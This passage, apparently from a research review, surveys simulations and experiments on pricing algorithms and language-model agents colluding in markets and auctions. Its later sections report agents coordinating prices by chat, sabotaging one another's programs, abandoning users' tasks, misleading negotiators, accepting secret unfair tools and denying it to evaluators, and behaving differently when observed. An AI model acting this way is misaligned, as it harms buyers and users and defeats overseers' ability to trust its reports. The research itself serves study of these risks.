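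The learning bias is also a weak basis for collusion, because any firm that corrected it and learned the true value of large orders would take profit from its biased rival. In their 2023 draft, Dou and colleagues noted that such collusion is more likely when traders use similar algorithms and none tries to gain an advantage with a better one. Competition between trading firms should therefore reduce this collusion over time, unless they all buy the same software or cannot tell that their programs are too cautious.

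The markets are also simplified. Kyle's model has a single asset and no order book, the public list of offers where real traders might see each other's moves. Tran and Yu trained no models larger than 4 billion parameters, and the only commercial models they tested were OpenAI's. Their test forces a deviation for just one period, so it could miss an agent that punishes only repeated cheating. The test also requires a market that researchers can copy. To test an agent already in use, they would have to build a replica of its market, or compare similar markets and accept less precise results.

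## Simulations: pricing algorithms with unequal or filtered data

The informed traders in the previous section's simulations all had the same data. Researchers who simulate pricing algorithms have also given two sellers different data, or let a third party filter the data both see.

Their work builds on *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in which Q-learning algorithms set prices for competing firms. The algorithms received each other's past prices as input, but could not communicate and had no prior information about the market. They usually settled on prices well above the one-period Nash equilibrium and somewhat below the monopoly level. If one firm cut its price, the other retaliated, and both then gradually returned to the old price. Collusion weakened as the number of firms rose, but was still substantial with three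 or four.

Calvano and colleagues checked whether their algorithms retaliated, to rule out spurious collusion. Spurious collusion may explain some earlier results, such as Waltman and Kaymak's simulations, in which algorithms that had no memory and placed no weight on future profit restricted output even more than algorithms that could punish a rival for cheating.

In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (2021), the same economists simulated sellers that could no longer observe each other. As in Green and Porter's model, a low market price could result from either cheating or weak demand. Given enough time to learn, the Q-learners still colluded. Whatever its cause, a low price set off a price war that was harsh at first and then faded.

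### When one seller knows more about the buyers

In *Algorithmic Collusion and Price Discrimination*, Xu, Zhang and Zhao (2024) gave two sellers private signals of what each buyer would pay. An August 2026 revision, retitled *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition*, keeps the main findings and adds detail on profits.

Two sellers offer a product that costs nothing to make, and one buyer arrives each period. The most the buyer would pay is a whole number from 5 to 20, with each value equally likely. The buyer takes the lower price if it is within that limit. A seller's data sort buyers into 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 groups. With 16 groups, the seller knows exactly what each buyer would pay. With one group, it can't tell buyers apart and charges everyone the same price. Neither seller sees the other's prices, so neither can punish a price cut directly. If both sellers played the one-period equilibrium,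 they would earn nothing, whatever data they had.

When one seller had full data and the other had none, both still made a profit. Xu and colleagues call the informed seller's pattern of prices "Bait-and-Restraint-Exploit". An example with invented prices shows how it works:

1. The uninformed seller charges everyone 10.
2. The informed seller charges slightly more than 10 to buyers who would pay 16 or more. It loses these five kinds of buyer to its rival, which is the bait.
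3. It charges the other eleven kinds only 3 and makes all of those sales. This is the restrained exploitation, since many of them would pay far more.

The uninformed seller earns 10 × 5/16, or about 3.1 per period. If it cut its price to 9, it would earn less from the buyers it has and win no others. To win the rest, it would have to charge less than 3, so it would earn less than 3 even if it sold to every buyer.

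The informed seller earns about 2.1. It could earn 5.9 by charging each of its buyers as much as possible without losing the sale, but its rival could then cut its price to slightly below 10, win six more kinds of buyer and more than double its own profit. By charging less, the informed seller removes the rival's incentive to make that cut.

In the simulations, the informed seller charged its own buyers an average of 34% of what they were willing to pay. It earned 2.10 per period, and the uninformed seller earned 2.24. If its rival's prices had stayed fixed, the uninformed seller could have earned at most 0.47 more per period by changing its price, while the informed seller could have earned up to 4.24 more, tripling its profit.

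Xu and colleagues describe the informed algorithm as "teaching" the other to collude, but they do not think it understands the strategy. In their explanation, when the informed algorithm undercuts its rival during training, the rival's estimated profit from high prices falls and it moves to lower ones. The informed algorithm then earns less, so its own estimated profit from undercutting falls too. By its estimates, giving up some buyers becomes profitable because the rival's price stays high.

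This pattern probably would not count as collusion under a definition that requires punishment. It is also fragile, because a firm that checked its program's prices against its own data would find a large and immediate gain from changing them.

### Who gains from the data

The results for several combinations of data are as follows:

| Groups seller A can tell apart | Groups seller B can tell apart | A earns | B earns |
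|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.44 | 3.59 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.23 | 3.40 |
| 16 | 1 | 2.10 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| 16 | 16 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

A seller with no data always earned more than a rival that had some. Xu and colleagues suggest that a seller limited to a single price is hard to draw into collusion, because it loses every buyer who cannot afford a higher price. On their account, the informed seller has to give up high-value buyers to make the higher price worthwhile for its rival.

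Some data still helped the seller that had it. Against an uninformed rival, a seller earned 3.23 with four groups and 2.56 with none. If firms could choose how much data to give their algorithms, the only stable outcome would be for one firm to use four groups and the other none. The firms could reach this outcome without any agreement, yet it gives the highest joint profit in the study and leaves buyers worst off. Buyers generally did better as the sellers' data became more detailed.

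When both sellers had the same detailed data, they tended to divide the buyers between them. Each undercut the other for some groups and charged too much to win the others. Prices stayed high mainly for groups willing to pay a lot, while the sellers competed hard for the rest.

This division comes from how a Q-learner updates its estimates. After each sale, it adds the best estimate for the next buyer's group to the profit it just made. Profit from one group therefore raises the estimates for every other group, including those where the seller sells nothing. A price that wins no sales then looks acceptable, and the seller has less reason to try a lower one.

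More detailed data weakened collusion between equally informed sellers. With no data they earned 74% of what a monopolist with the same data could earn, and with full data only 26%. About three quarters of this fall appeared only when each seller used one algorithm for all 16 groups of buyers, so it had little to do with knowing the buyers better. When Xu and colleagues gave each group its own pair of algorithms, the sellers knew just as much but earned 61%. In another test, all buyers were alike and the 16 group labels carried no information, yet the sellers earned only 25%.

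Xu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use this effect by requiring meaningless labels in firms' data, which would reduce collusion without revealing anything about buyers. But a better algorithm would learn to ignore such labels.

The main patterns held across a range of discount factors and learning rates, and under SARSA, a related learning rule. When the algorithms could remember the last prices, collusion was much weaker and still declined as the number of groups rose. That test covered only equally informed sellers facing identical buyers, so it does not show whether baiting would persist if sellers could see and punish each other's price cuts.

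### When only one seller sees demand

Later work on sellers that do see each other's prices found that unequal data can hurt both. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) used the boom-and-slump market from the earlier example, with prices from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5. The table gives each seller's average profit under the most common pricing pattern. For comparison, half the monopoly profit would be 8.5.

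| Who sees current demand | Discount factor 0.96 | Discount factor 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers | 6.92 | 3.38 |
| Neither seller | 7.02 | 3.63 |
| Only one seller | 6.63 | 1.92 |

At 0.96, sellers most often charged the same price in booms and slumps (2.66 on average) even when they could see demand, so it mattered little if one of them could not.

When both sellers saw demand and the discount factor was 0.76, they usually charged less in a boom (1.05) than in a slump (2.11). Rotemberg and Saloner's theory predicts this pattern, although in this market only for discount factors below about 0.58. But if only one seller sees demand, its rival cannot tell a low boom price from cheating and retaliates, so the informed seller ends up charging the same low price in every period.

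Both sellers then earn 1.92, which is 43% less than when both see demand and barely more than the 1.88 they would earn if both always charged 0.5. Both charging 0.5 is a Nash equilibrium of the one-period game, since the only lower price is zero. At this discount factor, the data gap therefore removed nearly all the gain from collusion for both sellers, including the informed one.

Retaliation does not fully explain why prices were higher when both sellers saw demand. Ye forced one seller to cut its price in those markets, and at 0.76 the cut was profitable about 55% of the time. At 0.96, where the sellers kept a single price, the smallest possible cut was profitable in only 17% of cases in a slump and 31% in a boom.

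The result also depended on which data the programs kept in memory. In the main experiments, they stored the last prices but not the last level of demand. When Ye added the last level of demand, patient sellers no longer favored a single price, and in 57% of sessions they charged more in booms.

### A third party that filters demand data

Wang and Ye used the same two levels of demand, but only a third party could see which one applied. It told the sellers nothing, told them the truth, or reported every boom truthfully and some slumps as booms. Wang and Ye tested 50 discount factors from 0.50 to 0.99 and, when the third party misreported slumps, nine rates of misreporting. They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

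Profits generally rose with patience under all three rules. Impatient sellers earned more with full disclosure than with none, and patient sellers earned more with none, which is the reverse of what equilibrium theory predicts.

When the third party chose the best degree of blurring, the blurring rule brought sellers higher profits than full disclosure at every discount factor. Theory predicts this advantage only for fairly impatient sellers. It also predicts that the third party should blur less as sellers become more patient, but in the simulations impatient sellers earned most with little blurring and patient sellers earned most with a lot. For very patient sellers, disclosing nothing could bring the highest profits.

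Wang and Ye did not test a mechanism for the reversal. They point to a similar pattern in Ye's comparison of changing and fixed demand and conclude that Q-learners respond to information differently from the players in equilibrium theory.

The reversal remained in a robustness check that replaced the identical products with differentiated ones, using the kind of demand in Calvano and colleagues' 2020 study. A second check compared the blurring rule with a signal that was equally likely to be wrong in booms and slumps. Blurring only the slumps brought higher profits at every discount factor.

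Part of the reversal might arise because full disclosure gives each program more situations to learn about. Without disclosure, a seller's situation is the last pair of prices, which has 121 possible values. With full disclosure, it also includes the last and current levels of demand, for 484 possible values. Each program makes about 250,000 random choices during training, an average of roughly 188 for each combination of situation and price without disclosure and 47 with it. The robustness checks left this difference in place.

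The meaningless labels in Xu and colleagues' study show that adding situations can lower profits even when it adds no information. Uneven experimentation may not be the reason, because Xu and colleagues got similar results when they equalized it. The number of situations could explain why Wang and Ye's patient sellers did worse with disclosure, but not why their impatient sellers did better. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the sellers a random signal unrelated to demand.

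### Whether withholding data could backfire

Wang and Ye argue that restricting shared data could strengthen collusion between algorithms that give heavy weight to future profits. They apply this argument to American proposals to stop intermediaries such as RealPage from using competitors' nonpublic data.

In their simulations, the third party withheld information about demand, but each seller always saw its rival's last price, so they do not test that restriction directly. Data about competitors can also reveal cheating, and the theory of repeated games suggests that withholding such data makes collusion harder. Calvano and colleagues' 2021 results show that collusion can survive without such data, but not that collusion becomes stronger.

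The effect may also be small. In Ye's closely related market, patient sellers that saw demand earned only 1.4% less than sellers that did not. Profit does not fully measure harm, because buyers' losses depend on how prices vary between booms and slumps.

A more basic doubt is whether the results depend on the learning method. These Q-learners are tabular, so they revise one estimate at a time and cannot apply what they learn about a price of 3 to a price of 3.5. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites simulations by Asker and others in which collusion fell substantially once the algorithms had the information that demand falls as prices rise. It also cites a proof that collusion disappears in some models if an algorithm updates all its estimates at once. If simple improvements can remove the high prices, they could also change which disclosure rule is most profitable.

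Training also takes a long time. Ye's programs used the same learning rate and rate of experimentation as Wang and Ye's, and needed 2.3 million periods on average. With one price change per minute, that is more than four years. Xu and colleagues' programs needed about five million buyers, which is less of an obstacle for a large online platform. Calvano and colleagues note that their algorithms began to raise prices well before they finished learning, so the time until behavior is stable may overstate the delay before prices rise.

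All the experiments with unequal or filtered data had only two sellers, both using the same kind of algorithm. More sellers would not necessarily bring prices down to the competitive level, because the lock-in that Chica and colleagues studied can occur among any number of Q-learning firms. Their result does not show how disclosure would affect this lock-in.

In Wang and Ye's simulations, withholding demand data raised profits when the discount factor was close to 1. The discount factor should be close to 1 for software that changes prices often, which is one reason to think their warning applies to real markets.

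Xu and colleagues similarly argue that privacy rules could encourage collusion by leaving sellers with less detailed data about buyers. *Imperfect information, algorithmic price discrimination, and collusion* (2022), a theoretical paper, suggests that this depends on how accurate the data are. In its model, better signals about buyers make collusion harder to sustain only above a certain level of accuracy. If the signals are noisy enough, banning personalized prices can help prevent collusion.

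## Experiments: language models in markets

A language model can set prices without millions of rounds of practice, because it can draw on its instructions, a record of past rounds and what it learned about business in training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put copies of GPT-4 in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learners. They told each copy to maximize its long-run profit and let it keep short notes on its plans. The copies could not communicate, but within 300 rounds they were setting prices well above the competitive level, and their notes suggested that they were pricing to avoid a price war. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the prompt affected how high prices went.

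### When only one seller sees its rival's prices

Keppo and colleagues directly tested the effect of unequal data in the same kind of market. Their sellers were two copies of a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. Each product cost 1 to make, the competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged 1.92. The prompt gave each seller the cost, a discount factor of 0.95, and up to 100 past rounds of its own prices, sales and profits and its rival's prices. It did not explain how demand depended on price. Each condition had ten runs, and a run ended when the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds.

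When both sellers saw each other's past prices, they settled at 1.80 on average, 22% above the competitive price. When only one saw the other's past prices, the average was 1.58, 7% above the competitive price.

In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the less-informed seller chose 1.60 early on and stayed close to it, explaining that it had no data on its rival and preferred to be cautious. The informed seller tried 1.65 to see whether its rival would follow, but the rival could not see the change and did not respond. The informed seller later tested 1.55, noticed that its rival still charged 1.60, and stayed at 1.55.

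Under the study's demand formula, the informed seller earned 24% more at 1.55 than it would have in competition, and its rival earned 11% more at 1.60. If both had charged 1.80, each would have earned 47% more than in competition. The informed seller therefore did better than its rival but worse than if the rival had had the same data. Its most profitable reply to a price of 1.60 was about 1.53, so its price of 1.55 was little more than a sensible response to a rival that never changed its price.

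The result fits the theory that a seller is more tempted to undercut a rival that cannot see its prices. But Keppo and colleagues did not run a market in which neither seller saw the other's prices, so they cannot separate the effect of unequal data from that of less data. In the theory, one uninformed seller weakens collusion as much as two do. Another, simpler explanation for the low prices is that a seller with no data on its rival picked a cautious price and had little reason to change it.

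The effect was weaker in a check with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. In five runs per condition, prices averaged 2.31 with equal data, 57% above the competitive level, and 2.09 with unequal data, 42% above it. Both averages exceed the monopoly price, so the sellers lost profit by charging too much. If both sellers charged the average price, then with equal data they earned about 7% more than under competition, and with unequal data about 43% more. Taking data away from one seller lowered prices here but probably raised the sellers' profits.

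Ten runs are enough to show a difference for the DeepSeek model because its runs varied little. They are weak evidence about other models, as the GPT-5-mini results show.

### Other differences between sellers

Keppo and colleagues also paired a patient seller with one whose prompt set its discount factor to zero, and prices were 10% above the competitive level. When a 32-billion-parameter model competed with a 14-billion-parameter one, prices were 21% above that level, almost as high as with identical models, but they took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. The larger model held its price fairly steady and the smaller one gradually moved toward it. When a language model competed with a trained Q-learner, prices did not settle within 1,000 rounds and ended only 2% to 8% above the competitive level.

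More sellers made it harder to settle on a price. Keppo and colleagues compared the prices in all of these markets with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price is lower when there are more sellers. To correct for this, the last two columns below give the competitive price for each market, calculated from the same demand formula, and how far the sellers' prices were above it.

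| Sellers | Price reached | Above 1.47 | Competitive price for this number | Above that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers reached exactly the price a three-product monopolist would charge. The five sellers' prices never settled, and 1.51 is the average of the lowest price in each run's last round, but their prices were still further from the competitive level than the published 3% suggests.

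Keppo and colleagues also told GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, without telling them how to do so. Prices fell to about 1.04 with equal data and 1.44 with unequal data. The 1.04 price barely covers cost, so the instruction did not simply restore normal competition. Such an instruction may not work in other markets. In a quantity-setting market, a written prohibition failed, but enforced rules reduced collusion.

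### High prices without punishment

Unlike Tran and Yu, Keppo and colleagues did not force one seller to deviate, so these runs do not show whether a seller would punish a price cut. The models often wrote about avoiding price wars, but Tran and Yu's results show that such statements are weak evidence of retaliation.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in the same kind of market for 200 rounds, with 20 runs for each mix of models. All the sellers could see each other's prices. The models were the cheapest from four companies, with reasoning set as low as possible. The prompt, shortened from one by Fish and colleagues, did not mention undercutting, coordination or rivals' strategies.

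Four copies of Claude closed 79% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, four copies of Gemini 72% and four copies of DeepSeek 24%. Four copies of GPT-5 nano gained nothing, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. Prices can therefore rise even when the prompt does not suggest cooperation, but the results depend heavily on the model. GPT-5 nano's prices are hard to call collusion, since they did not benefit the sellers.

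In mixed markets, Gemini tended to raise the price, and the DeepSeek and Claude sellers charged a few cents less. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude and then Gemini. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five, so its rivals could take some of its customers with little risk. Lee compares this to price leadership, an old theory in which one firm sets a high price and the firms that follow it make more of the sales. The high price lasts because the leader tolerates small cuts at its own expense, not because it threatens the other firms.

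### Auctions in which sellers can talk

The sellers in these pricing experiments all had the same cost. When each agent knows only its own cost or value, messages might help sellers agree on a price.

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, simulated a metals market with five buyers and five sellers. In each of 30 rounds, every buyer could bid for one lot and every seller could ask a price for one. The market matched the highest bids with the lowest asks, and a pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the ask. A lot cost every seller $80 and was worth $100 to every buyer, but each agent's prompt included only its own figure. In the basic version, GPT-4.1 sellers could send one message per round to all the other sellers. The prompt did not suggest a use for the messages, though Agrawal and colleagues expected capable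 models to take the channel itself as a hint.

They then added two kinds of pressure. In one version, an overseer model read the sellers' messages, and the sellers knew it. If the overseer found strong signs of collusion, the sellers could send no more than five characters per message from then on. In the other version, the chief executive told each seller in a note that management was tracking its average sale price and would decommission the seller if its margins were not healthy.

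The last column below is a rough estimate, found by dividing total profit by the average profit per lot.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold, out of a possible 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and monitoring | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, monitoring and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

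Sellers that could talk tried to collude. They asked for higher prices, set more similar prices and wrote more about coordinating, but they sold fewer lots and earned less in total. Buyers' combined gain also fell, from about $980 to about $410 on a rough estimate. With only ten sessions per condition, the confidence intervals overlap, so even the fall in profit is uncertain.

Monitoring lowered prices, although some sellers kept signaling with single characters such as a downward arrow. A note from the chief executive pressuring the sellers raised prices and overrode the effect of monitoring. The higher prices do not necessarily mean more collusion, because the note gave each seller a reason to refuse a low price even if it had never heard from the others.

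The benchmark is also weak. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between cost and value, but with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, any price from $80 to $100 would clear the market.

High asks can also arise without coordination. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, ran auctions with three buyers and three sellers who each submitted a single price and could neither talk nor retaliate. In one condition, agents knew their own value or cost and how the buyers and sellers ranked. In another, they knew every exact figure. With exact figures, they demanded better prices, and many pairs that could have gained from a trade did not trade. The share of possible gains achieved fell from 95% to 64% for Claude Opus 5.5 agents and from 97% to 62% for Grok 4.7 agents. Each agent was trying to capture more of the gain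 for itself, and the result looked much like Agrawal and colleagues' market under pressure.

### What messages add when costs are private

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes another simulated auction, in which sellers had different costs. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds. They could see past trades but not the current round's bids and asks, and any agent could privately message any other. The prompt told agents to maximize their total profit and did not mention coordination.

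Sellers used the chat to agree on minimum prices and to take turns making the best sale. Some announced their costs. One Grok 4 seller told another to sit out when it could not trade at a profit. A Claude Sonnet 4 seller wrote, "We've pushed clearing prices from 66 to 83."

Messages can help sellers who do not know each other's costs in several ways, including by letting them agree on a minimum price. Suppose three sellers have costs of 40, 60 and 65, and one of them asks 62. The others cannot tell whether this seller has a cost of 60 and is making a small profit, or has a cost of 40 and is already keeping its price high. If they have agreed on a minimum of 80, they do not need to know, because any lower ask breaks the agreement. However, sellers who see only past trades may not always notice a violation.

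Taking turns also removes the reason members of a bidding ring have to lie about their costs. A fixed rotation gives every seller a turn whatever their cost, so nobody has to prove what their costs are. It wastes some profit, because sellers with high costs also get turns. Asking an unprofitable seller to sit out avoids that waste but brings back the reason to lie. The study does not compare sellers' announced costs with their true costs, so it is unclear how honest they were.

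The evidence for widespread collusion in this auction is not strong. Another model, OpenAI's o3, read the logs and scored each agent for illegal conduct from 0 to 10. The share of games with a score of at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. The study had no version without chat and no competitive price for comparison, so it shows that sellers made agreements but not how much these raised prices. The prompt told agents that they were only an execution algorithm and that another system handled risk checks, which may have made them less cautious about the law.

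Some of the high scores are questionable too. When sellers could not message each other, several arranged a price with a particular buyer. A Claude Opus 4 seller repeatedly asked 40 while the buyer bid 64, so that they traded at 52. Such an agreement may break the rules of an auction and shut out rivals, but it is not collusion among sellers.

### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports price coordination in one experiment, sabotage in another, and a separate test of how agents share information.

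In the pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods with the same unit cost, and each tried to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When they had no private channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny on a public board.

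Anthropic calls both the explicit agreements and the matching prices collusion. The agreements are good evidence that the sellers tried to collude, but the matching prices are not, because sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price, close to cost, if they competed hard. Anthropic doesn't report the prices or the number of runs.

Copies of one model may also make the same choices because they think alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a piece of software. This similarity does not always help them cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents adopted the same strategy and all defected at the same time.

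The information experiment divided facts among four agents who had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, and only one agent knew each fact that pointed to the right one. The agents discussed the choice and voted. Groups of Mythos 5, the strongest model tested, chose correctly in about 85% of 400 cases. Groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

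The agents had no reason to hide anything, so conflicting interests don't explain their failure to cooperate. The failure suggests that most of these models would also be poor at running a cartel that depends on pooling each member's private information. Agreeing on a single minimum price requires much less pooling. The result for Mythos 5 suggests that the limitation may not last.

In the sabotage experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about each other. Every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. Agents locked each other out of the system, wrote scripts that kept shutting down the others' programs and disguised their own code as a rival's. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs. In most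 runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict either ended by force or did not end.

Each agent's instructions were private information here, and because the other agents didn't know them, a misunderstanding became a fight. The runs that ended in a truce were often those in which agents explained their goals to each other. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents then held a speed contest between the languages, and the losers gave up their own task. As Anthropic points out, this meant abandoning what their users had asked for, so a truce between agents can also be a problem for users.

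### When a better-informed agent bargains

Exploitation differs from collusion in that one agent uses what it knows to gain at the other's expense. It needs no agreement and can happen in a single deal, so bargaining experiments are a simple way to study it.

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), language models bargained over groceries as buyer and seller for up to six rounds. In each round, both sides sent a message and a price, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer offered at least what the seller asked. The seller had a lowest acceptable price and the buyer a highest one. In some trials, one side was told both limits and the other was told only a range for its opponent's limit. Five models each played both roles, with 80 trials per condition.

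In all five language models, the uninformed side got more of the gain from trade than the informed side, although economic theory predicts that the informed side will usually get most of it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an uninformed buyer got 70% of the gain and an uninformed seller got 68%. If a seller will accept no less than $1.60 for a bag of rice and a buyer will pay no more than $2.60, these shares give a price of about $1.90 when only the seller knows both limits and $2.28 when only the buyer does.

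The uninformed agents did well because they started with extreme offers. In about two thirds of trials, their opening price was beyond what the other side could accept, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides had full information. The informed agents opened more modestly and conceded more, even though they had a clear advantage. They also tried to mislead the other side, but this did not get them a better price. A separate model rated their honesty at 1.0 to 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true.

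Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that telling only the seller what the buyer cared about helped the buyer more than the seller. The models worked out their partner's priorities quite accurately but often used this knowledge to accommodate the partner.

These results do not mean that information is harmless. In the trials by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, a deal was always possible and the same model played both sides. An agent that opens with an extreme offer may do worse against a tougher opponent, or when the other side can walk away. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave a supplier private facts about a purchaser, such as how urgently it needed the goods and that it had no other supplier. The supplier exploited the purchaser when it knew much more than the purchaser did, and when it knew moderately more,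 the two sometimes failed to trade. Knowing that the other side has no alternative may be more useful in a negotiation than knowing the most it would pay.

The effect of information also depends on the model. Erdogan and colleagues scored bargains from 0 for no deal to 1 for an equal split. When both agents knew the exact cost and value, rather than only whether a profitable deal existed, Grok 4.7's score fell from 0.71 to 0.17, while GPT-6 Sol's rose from 0.71 to 0.83.

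Training can also make a model that exploits its information advantage poorly do so well. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to maximize its own profit in these negotiations. As an informed buyer, it lowered the price by 45% of the available gain. As an informed seller, it raised the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. With the more effective method, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average by trading. Training also made the agents less honest, although nothing in it rewarded lying.

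When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model to play both buyer and seller against itself, the seller became too aggressive and the two sides closed fewer deals. Their combined gain fell by up to 14% of the total available. Agents trained this way might make unreliable cartel partners, since each would have learned to take as much as it could from the other. But the experiment had no third party to exploit and no later deals to protect, either of which could make cooperation more profitable.

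## Experiments: language models offered a secret advantage or checking each other's work

High prices in a market experiment can have causes other than collusion, so they rarely prove that an agent chose to collude. Researchers can observe that choice more directly by offering agents a way to collude that they can refuse. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, did this in two four-player games.

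### Accepting an offer described as unfair

Liar's Bar is a bluffing game in which a player lays one to three cards face down and claims they match the round's target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and the loser of a challenge pulls the trigger of a revolver with one bullet in six chambers. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a nearby river. A player can also freeze a neighbor for five steps.

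Zeng and Rudzicz offered agents two secret tools: a private channel to another player, and strategic advice (a "hint") that only the agent and its partner would see. In the standard offer, the researchers told agents outright that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. Agents could refuse without penalty. An agent that accepted had to name a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

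The table gives the percentage of offers that each model accepted, with the channel first and the hint second. The neutral wording still described the tool as private, but did not call it unfair or mention fighting other players. Each percentage is based on 50 to 500 offers.

| Model | Described as unfair | Neutral wording | Ethical concerns added |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 95 / 100 |
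| Mistral-7B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 81 / 83 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 62 / 55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Mixtral-8×7B, LLaMA-3-70B, LLaMA-3.1-70B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 / 98 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 3 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 / 0 | 58 / 90 | 0 / 0 |
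| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 49 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 / 68 | 100 / 100 | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 / 28 | 100 / 100 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 56 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 100 | not tested |

Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer described as unfair, but both often accepted the same tools when the wording was neutral. Claude still refused when only the statement that the tool was unfair was removed. Someone who wanted agents to collude would have no reason to call the tool unfair, so the neutral offers are probably a better guide to behavior in practice.

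The neutral offers are also harder to judge, because an agent that finds a private channel in a game may reasonably assume that the rules allow it. Zeng and Rudzicz still consider refusal the right answer, because the other players never agreed to the tool and cannot detect it. They also checked whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B accept any neutrally worded tool. The two models accepted such a tool at most 37% of the time when it was open to all players.

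Removing the instruction to maximize survival and points changed how some models behaved. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell to 24% for the hint and 68% for the channel. Gemini 2.5 Flash and all the open models that had accepted before continued to do so.

A model could recognize that a tool was unfair and still accept it. GPT-4.1 mentioned the unfair advantage in 90% of its explanations for accepting, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it in 88% of its explanations for refusing. In another test, Zeng and Rudzicz repeated the offer ten times with increasingly strong ethical arguments against it. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell to 40% by the tenth offer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 never refused.

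One model that refuses to collude can block many alliances. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 nearly always chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their partner for the hint, and Claude declined every invitation. As a result, only 3% of the hint offers to GPT-4.1 and 5% of those to DeepSeek-R1 led to an alliance.

### Denying it afterwards

Zeng and Rudzicz varied what the prompt said about an outside evaluator for the four newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the unfair hint 68% of the time when the prompt mentioned no evaluator or one that could not see the decision, and 36% when the evaluator could see the decision. Claude Sonnet 5 refused even the neutral offers whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, including one that could not see the decision.

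Zeng and Rudzicz then asked agents that had accepted a neutral offer whether they had done so. If the observer could check the record, the agents almost always told the truth. If the observer would see only the agent's answer, Claude Sonnet 5 denied accepting every time. GPT-5.5 denied it in 47% of cases when admitting it carried no penalty, and Claude Opus 5 never denied it. In 65 of the 72 denials, the agent also chose to keep the tool.

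The two OpenAI models denied accepting secret tools but never denied accepting fair ones. Claude Sonnet 5 often denied accepting fair tools too, so its denials may reflect a general reaction to evaluators more than an attempt to hide collusion. In either case, an agent's account is soft information, so a principal needs the system's records to know what its agents have accepted.

### What the allies did with their advantage

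Four small open models then played whole series of games, with three runs per condition. In Liar's Bar, the allies received their tool at game 20 of 50. With the channel, the share of claims they challenged fell from 98% to 31%. About 74% of their messages contained a promise not to challenge the partner, though no prompt had asked for one, and 80% revealed the sender's cards. Allies with the hint also challenged less, but the hint included an instruction not to challenge each other.

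The average scores per game before and after the allies received each tool were as follows:

| Game and tool | Allies before | Allies after | Others before | Others after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar, channel | 10.3 | 31.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
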